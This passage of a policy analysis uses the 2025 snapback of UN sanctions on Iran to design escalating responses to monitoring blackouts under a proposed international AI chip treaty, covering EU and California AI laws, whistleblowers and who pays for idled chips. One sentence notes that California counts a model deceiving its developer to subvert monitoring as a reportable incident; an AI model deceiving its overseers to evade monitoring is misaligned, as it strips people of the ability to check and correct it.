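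Iran's 2015 nuclear deal included a consequence agreed in advance, known as "snapback". If a party complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto.

France, Britain and Germany made the complaint on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Twelve days later Iran signed the Cairo agreement on inspections, but the three governments decided this was not enough. A Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran soon declared the Cairo agreement void and formally ended it in November.

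The mechanism worked as its designers intended, but inspectors did not get into the bombed sites. Russia and China called the return of sanctions invalid, which reduced the pressure on Iran because China was the main buyer of its oil. Steps taken the next year did not get inspectors in either. *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in June the board demanded access but did not involve the Security Council. The board involved the Council in September, but in November four Western governments were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

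Critics of escalation argue that harsh responses drive hosts out of monitoring, because a host that has already been punished has little left to lose. The end of the Cairo agreement supports this view, and so does North Korea's expulsion of inspectors in 2009. But Iran kept admitting inspectors to undamaged sites for months after the sanctions returned, until the war of February 2026. Milder steps, such as the board's demand in June, also failed. Since Iran was at war or expecting one for much of this time, the case can't show how much the sanctions mattered.

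The Iran case shows a flaw in snapback that an AI agreement could avoid. The sanctions were easy to restore but are hard to lift, because lifting them takes a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Iran could not end them just by admitting inspectors. Each step on the ladder, by contrast, ends when the host does the specific thing it failed to do.

Leaving should also be worse for the host than staying. The draft treaty would let only members own or operate large numbers of AI chips, with a presumption against selling chips to anyone else. Since chips last only a few years, losing access would soon hurt a state that depended on imports. It would hurt China less, because China makes some of its own.

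### States and firms

A government can fine a firm, withdraw its operating licence, get a court order, or send police to switch off its chips, but a verifier can do none of these things to a state. The responses Baker and colleagues list for states are sanctions, export controls, withdrawal of shared benefits or security guarantees, matching non-compliance and, at the extreme, cyber or physical attacks. Nearly all of these also hurt whoever applies them.

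Domestic law already sets out escalating responses to failures of monitoring equipment. In the United States, a truck driver whose electronic logbook fails must tell the employer within 24 hours and keep paper records, and the employer has eight days to fix the device. European Union rules for fishing boats are stricter. If a boat's satellite tracker fails, the master must report the boat's position by other means, and the boat generally can't leave port again until the tracker works.

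Current AI laws include no agreed responses to a monitoring blackout, because they rely on reports that developers write themselves. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can fine a developer that withholds information or refuses access to a model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Reportable incidents there include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That covers some sabotage by AI systems, but not a power cut or an employee damaging the monitoring equipment.

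Neither law requires a developer to stop computing if a report is late. California's maximum penalty is about what it costs to rent 100,000 H100s for five hours, so on its own it would not deter a firm that wanted to hide a training run. The European fine might, since 3 per cent of turnover is €300 million for a firm with a turnover of €10 billion.

Whistleblowers are also a greater threat to firms than to states. An employee can report a firm to the government of the country they are both in, and California law protects some who do. But someone who exposes a secret state project may face prison. The draft treaty would therefore void contracts that forbid disclosure and have member states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

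Under an international agreement, a firm's blackout also raises the question of whether its government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest using the duty to report as a test, because a government should usually learn of a violation on its territory before a foreign verifier does. If the government reports the blackout at once and makes the firm idle its chips on time, that is good evidence that it was not complicit.

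### When the host is the victim

Hosts need protection from blame for blackouts they did not cause. A rival may cut the cable, or the verifier's own control room may fail. Iran, for example, says its attackers caused the disruption to monitoring there. On the ladder, a host would be at fault only for what it failed to do after an attack, such as reporting on its material or, for chips, keeping them switched off.

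The chips would still have to stop, whoever caused the blackout, because unmonitored chips can do forbidden work. If the verifier's equipment or staff caused it, the verifier should pay for the lost chip time, and if investigators can identify an attacker, the attacker should pay. When the cause is unknown, a rule that the host always pays would let a rival inflict a $137 million loss by disabling the monitors at one large site for a month. If the verifier always paid, a host with idle chips could break its own monitors and collect the money. Splitting the cost equally would halve both incentives.

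A verifier could also cause a shutdown by refusing to issue licences. As a safeguard, licences could be extended automatically whenever the host's monitoring data had reached a neutral body, even if the verifier had not signed. The verifier would then have to give reasons for stopping the chips.

The most dangerous abuse would be to use a blackout as a pretext for an attack. The draft treaty allows a member to take "Protective Actions", including military strikes on AI hardware, on credible evidence of a serious violation. It also asks other members not to treat such actions as provocations if they are measured. If a presumed violation counted as credible evidence, a state that could disable a rival's monitors and keep its engineers from repairing them might create its own justification for bombing the site. A presumed violation should therefore lead only to reversible steps, such as idling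 more chips, stopping chip sales or sending more inspectors.
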